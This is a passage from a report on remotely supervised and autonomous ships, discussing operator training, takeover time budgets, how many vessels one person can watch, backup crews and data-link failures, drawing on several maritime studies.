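| Planned track with times | No | Yes, if the operator knows why passing ahead is dangerous |
| Rule applied | No | Yes, if the software names the right rule and then breaks it |
| Comparison with alternatives | No | Perhaps, if the reason for preferring port looks weak |
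| Options coloured by legality | No | Yes, if the software has classified the encounter correctly |

The interface layers that are easiest for a newcomer to use, such as coloured options, depend most on the software being right. The camera view depends on it least but takes the most skill to interpret. An interface can therefore replace a good deal of the knowledge needed to judge a plan, but much less of what is needed to notice that the plan is based on wrong information.

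The interface can also hide an operator's lack of navigational knowledge from an employer. As long as the display is correct, an operator who follows the green line makes the same decisions as a navigator who understands it. An employer could run a centre for months and find out which operators lack the knowledge only when the display is wrong.

One remedy is a second system that interprets the scene differently. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes one that uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together. Ordinary collision avoidance software calculates with positions and speeds, so it cannot take into account that a diver's flag means people are in the water. The new system identifies the navigable water in a camera image and draws several short routes through it. The model then chooses one cautious route, or holds the vessel in position, until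 the operator takes over with a joystick. The system cannot change the overall voyage plan.

In 40 harbour scenes, the system's choices matched people's judgements better than those of simple geometry-only methods, and it kept the vessel further away in scenes with a fire. Models that responded in under ten seconds recognised most of what slower ones did. A ship at 12 knots travels about 60 metres in ten seconds, which hardly matters in the crossing, but a canal ferry at 3 knots travels 15 metres, nearly twice the length of milliAmpere2.

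Such a model might recognise the sailing boat even if the ordinary detector had missed it, because its training covers far more than a short list of vessel types. But it still depends on the ship's cameras, so glare or a wet lens could make both systems fail at once. A small ferry with thrusters can also hold its position, which a loaded cargo ship cannot do. On short ferry crossings, a second system and a newcomer who knows the local water could together cover some of what a navigator would notice. This gives some support to the weak claim about those crossings, but less to the strong claim about cargo ships.

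Apart from the workstation trial on milliAmpere1, six of these studies had people use or interpret a display: the Swedish test of AIM, the two studies by Madsen and colleagues, the transparency experiment with 34 navigators, the study of contrastive explanations and the takeover trial of the vision-language system. Of these six, only the takeover trial included people without sea training. They made up three of its five participants, and the warning they received was correct. The canal experiment by Veitch and colleagues, which included gamers, found that warnings helped people take control sooner, but those warnings were also correct. Navigators' approval of the other displays is weak evidence about people without sea training, because navigators could check the displays against their own plans.

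## How much time an operator has and how many ships one person can watch

How much an operator needs to know depends partly on how much time they have. A newcomer who has no plan of their own to compare with the display can still ask a navigator if there is time. With ten minutes, they only have to notice that something is wrong and call, but with ten seconds they have to steer or stop the ship themselves. An operator who watches more ships has less time for each.

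### The time budget

The time budget runs from the first visible sign of a problem to the accident. Five things have to fit into it:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the ship's response ≤ time available

The operator has to see the warning sign, work out what is happening, choose a manoeuvre and enter it at the controls. Training and good screens may shorten these steps. The ship then needs time to turn, slow down or move clear, and how much time depends on the ship and on how wide a gap the operator wants.

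In the canal experiment by Veitch and colleagues, participants had 20 or 60 seconds. In the crossing worked through earlier, the ships would collide after 15 minutes. An operator making a 30-degree turn must start it with about seven minutes left to pass half a mile clear. The table compares the longer canal incident with this crossing.

| | Canal ferry | Cargo ship in the crossing |
|---|---|---|
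| From first sign to collision | 60 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Needed for the manoeuvre | More than 5 seconds, to move one ferry length | About 7 minutes, to pass half a mile clear |
| Left for people | Less than 55 seconds | About 8 minutes |
| Left if a colleague needs 3 minutes to take control | Nothing | About 5 minutes |

The cargo ship's figures are for an instant turn in open water. If the other ship appeared from behind a headland three minutes before the collision, even a 60-degree turn would leave a gap of only about 0.4 miles. A ferry operator can often gain time by stopping, but a cargo ship's operator rarely can.

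Newcomers could most easily learn to handle small ferries, but these leave an operator the least time to call for help. Cargo ships in open water leave more time, but the traffic around them is harder to judge.

### How long people need to take control

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Gdynia Maritime University, 2025). To the captain, the ship has been running itself until the call, as an autonomous ship would. Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz make the same comparison in *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, for a planned system that would navigate for up to eight hours with nobody on the bridge. Both papers call this a takeover, but it is closer to a handover because someone or something prompts the captain.

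Hochgeschurz and colleagues also distinguish expected from unexpected calls. If a ship always needs a person in shallow water, the officer knows in advance when to be there, as at an ordinary change of watch. A remote operations centre could schedule a navigator for those parts of the voyage. It can't do that for complicated traffic, which can arise at any time, so the unexpected calls limit what a centre can leave to a newcomer.

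The captains in the Gdynia survey gave these average estimates:

| Situation | Minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 | Not given |
| Routine calls | 6.1 | Not given |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 | 8.1 |

On average, captains had about seven minutes left after taking control in their most recent emergency and five in their most stressful one. Five minutes is a short time. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles in that time, and in the crossing, a 30-degree turn begun that late gains only 0.4 miles. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes to respond to an emergency, and the slowest needed ten.

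These are estimates from memory, and only 37 captains answered every question. They also include the walk to the bridge, which a navigator at the next desk would not have to make. The survey does not separate the time spent walking from the time spent understanding the situation, so it cannot show how much time having a navigator nearby would save.

The correlation between length of experience and response speed was almost exactly zero. But everyone in the survey was a qualified captain, so we can infer little from this about how fast a newcomer would respond.

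The survey gives some reason to keep a person at the screens, even one who could not resolve the situation alone. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's briefing effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. A navigator called by software alone would not get that briefing. However, trained officers gave those briefings, and someone without their training might leave out something important.

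The most stressful calls were most often about collision avoidance. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that officers may have called too late. A less confident newcomer might call sooner, or might recognise the danger later.

People who are already at the controls can respond faster. Wróbel and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024, the canal study by Cheng and colleagues and one on highly automated inland vessels, for takeover times of around 20 seconds or more. *Preparation Times* (Shyshova, Gadhavi and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as the inland experiment, also draws on experiments to discuss limits for taking control of highly automated systems. Twenty seconds is better treated as a minimum for someone at the desk than as enough time for a centre to expect a good manoeuvre. An inland vessel at 10 knots travels about 100 metres in that time.

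### Six ships for one operator

The best-known figure is six ships per operator, proposed by MUNIN, a European research project that studied uncrewed bulk carriers on ocean voyages from 2012 to 2015. Watching several ships at once is easiest on the open ocean, and Porathe also expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean passages.

According to Arholm, the MUNIN operator would look closely at each of six ships for five minutes, then keep a general watch on all of them for half an hour. The project's final report did not explain how the team had tested the number of ships or the routine, and it marked the results as inconclusive.

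Under this routine, the operator looks closely at each ship once an hour, for five minutes. If a 15-minute encounter begins at a random moment, the chance that it overlaps with that ship's close look is (15 + 5)/60, or one in three. Otherwise, the operator has to spot the problem during the general watch or wait for an alarm.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested a MUNIN control centre with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a workstation with a dashboard for each of six ships. Each dashboard had nine panels that turned green, yellow or red, so an operator had 54 panels to watch. After about two hours' preparation, the participants spent two days on five scenarios, which included engine faults, heavy weather and a ship that broke the COLREGs.

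One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. In the collision scenario, the operator tried to solve the problem alone and later admitted, "I called the captain late". The operator had to ask for help through a supervisor, and there was no rule for when to do so. The captain then had to make the final decision without having followed the situation. Man and colleagues call the captain the weakest link in the team's awareness.

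Unfinished software caused some of the trouble, and five participants are too few to estimate how often such delays would occur. Every operator had six ships, so the trial did not test whether three would have been manageable. It showed that an experienced captain on call is not enough if the operator doesn't know when to call.

In a later Chalmers trial, six people acted as shore operators, using a prototype built on a full ship's bridge system. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man, Weber and colleagues, 2018) again reports delays in decision-making, along with automation bias and a loss of "ship sense", the feel for how a vessel is moving.

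Arholm directly compared people watching different numbers of ships at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. Four people watched one ship, four watched three, and five watched six, in four half-hour scenarios. Those with more ships reported a higher workload and lower situation awareness, although only the difference between one ship and six was clearly significant. Average reaction times were 37 seconds with one ship, 25 with three and 52 with six. With so few people, chance could easily explain the differences in reaction time.

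Some participants took control of the wrong ship because selecting a ship changed some of the screens but not the control window. Twice, a participant watching six ships slowed one down by hand, turned to the others and came back to find it aground. In the incident that needed the fastest response, participants took 65 seconds on average to respond, and most ran aground or collided.

Arholm left out audible alarms so that participants would not rely on them, and a better interface would probably prevent some of these errors. But all 13 participants had maritime experience, so the errors also show that people who know how to navigate can still lose track of which ship they are controlling. The participants' estimates of how many ships one person could safely handle ranged from two to more than ten.

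### When a second ship needs help

Working centres have been more cautious than MUNIN. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly, a Norwegian company that operates autonomous ships, got approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore. It moved to two vessels per operator that October and began a three-vessel trial in February 2026. The ships in the trial still had bridge crews, so the trial could not show whether one person ashore could manage three ships alone.

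The SEAMLESS project demonstrated its fleet management in the Oslofjord in late May and early June 2026. ETP-Logistics' *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* describes a centre that combines navigation, sensor, communication and cargo data in one interface, from which operators can intervene. A crew busy with one troubled ship passes a second one to another crew. SINTEF does not say how long this transfer takes, but the second crew would face much the same task as a captain called to the bridge.

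A simple illustration shows how often a centre might need that second crew. Suppose that each ship raises an alert every two hours on average, independently of the others, and that each alert takes ten minutes to deal with. With n ships, the chance that another one calls during an alert is

P = 1 − e^(−(n − 1) × 10/120)

| Ships | Alerts in an eight-hour watch | Time spent on alerts | Chance that another ship calls during an alert |
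|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 minutes | 0% |
| 3 | 12 | 2 hours | 15% |
| 6 | 24 | 4 hours | 34% |

With three ships, this would happen about twice in a watch. With six, it would happen about eight times, or once an hour, so the second crew would need to be available throughout.

The alert rate and duration are invented, and real alerts are not independent. Fog can hinder every ship in the same strait, and a failed mobile network can cut off several at once, so two ships would need help at the same time more often than the formula predicts.

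Fewer false alarms would help. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on interviews and observations of 44 maritime professionals by researchers at the technology company ABB. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of its alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. If half the alerts in the illustration were false and the centre eliminated them, the chance of a second call with six ships would fall from 34 to 19 per cent.

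At one centre in the ABB study, a backup operator takes over monitoring the rest of the fleet when an operator is busy with a critical event. The operator who already understands the emergency can then stay with it while the backup watches the other ships for problems the software has missed. But participants thought this arrangement could fail with larger fleets.

The backup operator may also confuse the ships. Participants in the ABB study described a "carryover effect", in which an operator assumes that what is true of one vessel, such as its battery state or the traffic around it, is also true of another. Certified navigators could make this mistake too.

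Another operator in the study envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six ships. That is two or three ships per navigator, well short of six per person. In the Norwegian project that SINTEF describes, only the chief engineer has moved ashore so far, and oversees three ships. The navigator is due to follow, then the captain.

### When the connection fails

If the data link fails, the operator ashore can do nothing, however well trained. Man and Persson saw a connection drop while visiting one centre. Specialists in remote pilotage also told them that a delay of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres.

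If every connection to a remotely controlled vessel fails while the wheelhouse is empty, the vessel may continue under power, and perhaps turning, with nobody in control. The most detailed study of this risk is *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025), done at MARIN for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterways agency. It covers inland vessels and concludes that a competent person must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel can automatically keep itself safe for at least three minutes. This would give the boatmaster (the inland equivalent of a captain) time to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and take control.

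The three minutes are an assumption, but they are close to the Gdynia captains' estimate. At 8 knots, a vessel travels about 740 metres in that time. Schipper and Hijdra therefore do not consider a track pilot a sufficient safeguard, because it steers along a set line and cannot detect and avoid other vessels or bridges.

Schipper and Hijdra recommend sufficient backup connections and describe three independent data channels as a suitable arrangement. Two together should carry everything the operator needs. If only one is left, it should carry the most important data and controls while the crew ends remote operation. They also analysed data from a vessel on the Rhine with 14 transfers of control and about seven hours of remote operation. Six of the transfers were only brief tests, and the others showed no sign of an emergency. This is encouraging for planned transfers, but there is far too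 little data to estimate how often a connection will fail.

According to the study, the operator ashore should also have no button that ends remote control immediately, unless the vessel can keep itself safe. If it cannot, the operator must keep navigating until someone on board takes over. A newcomer who had learned only to recognise trouble and call for help could not keep navigating.

These recommendations are for vessels that a person steers from shore. An autonomous ship may be able to avoid traffic without a connection, and would then meet the three-minute condition. But three minutes are not enough if nobody is on board, because the ship has to stay safe on its own until the connection returns or help arrives, which could take hours on the open sea.

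### Who has to be at the desk

The strongest argument for allowing only trained seafarers in the centre is that an emergency may require knowledge of the COLREGs and leave no time to call anyone. MARIN's study partly fits this view, because it assumes that both the boatmaster on board and the operator ashore are certified. But the canal experiment showed that certified people also need enough time. A captain who watches six ships will know little about each situation when an alert comes, so the employer may lose much of the benefit of the captain's experience.

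An operator without maritime training must be able to stop a small ferry or steer it clear alone, because the control centre cannot rely on a navigator to take over within seconds. This favours one operator per ferry, at least at first, with regular practice in handling sudden incidents. On a cargo ship in open water, the operator may have time to call a navigator, but the centre still needs to have one available.

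A separate qualification for the remote role fits that arrangement best, as long as the navigator is free when needed. Suppose three monitors watch three ships each and share one navigator. If alerts come as often as in the earlier illustration, and a quarter of them need the navigator for ten minutes each, there is a 15 per cent chance that another ship will need the navigator during those ten minutes. An authority that certifies remote operators could therefore also limit the number of ships per monitor and the number of monitors per navigator.

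A fixed rule for when to call the navigator would prevent some of the hesitation seen at Chalmers. In the crossing, a monitor might have to call whenever another ship is due to pass within half a mile in the next 12 minutes. If the navigator then needed three minutes, a 30-degree turn would still leave about 0.7 miles. But software could apply the same rule, so the monitor would be needed mainly to notice what the software had missed.
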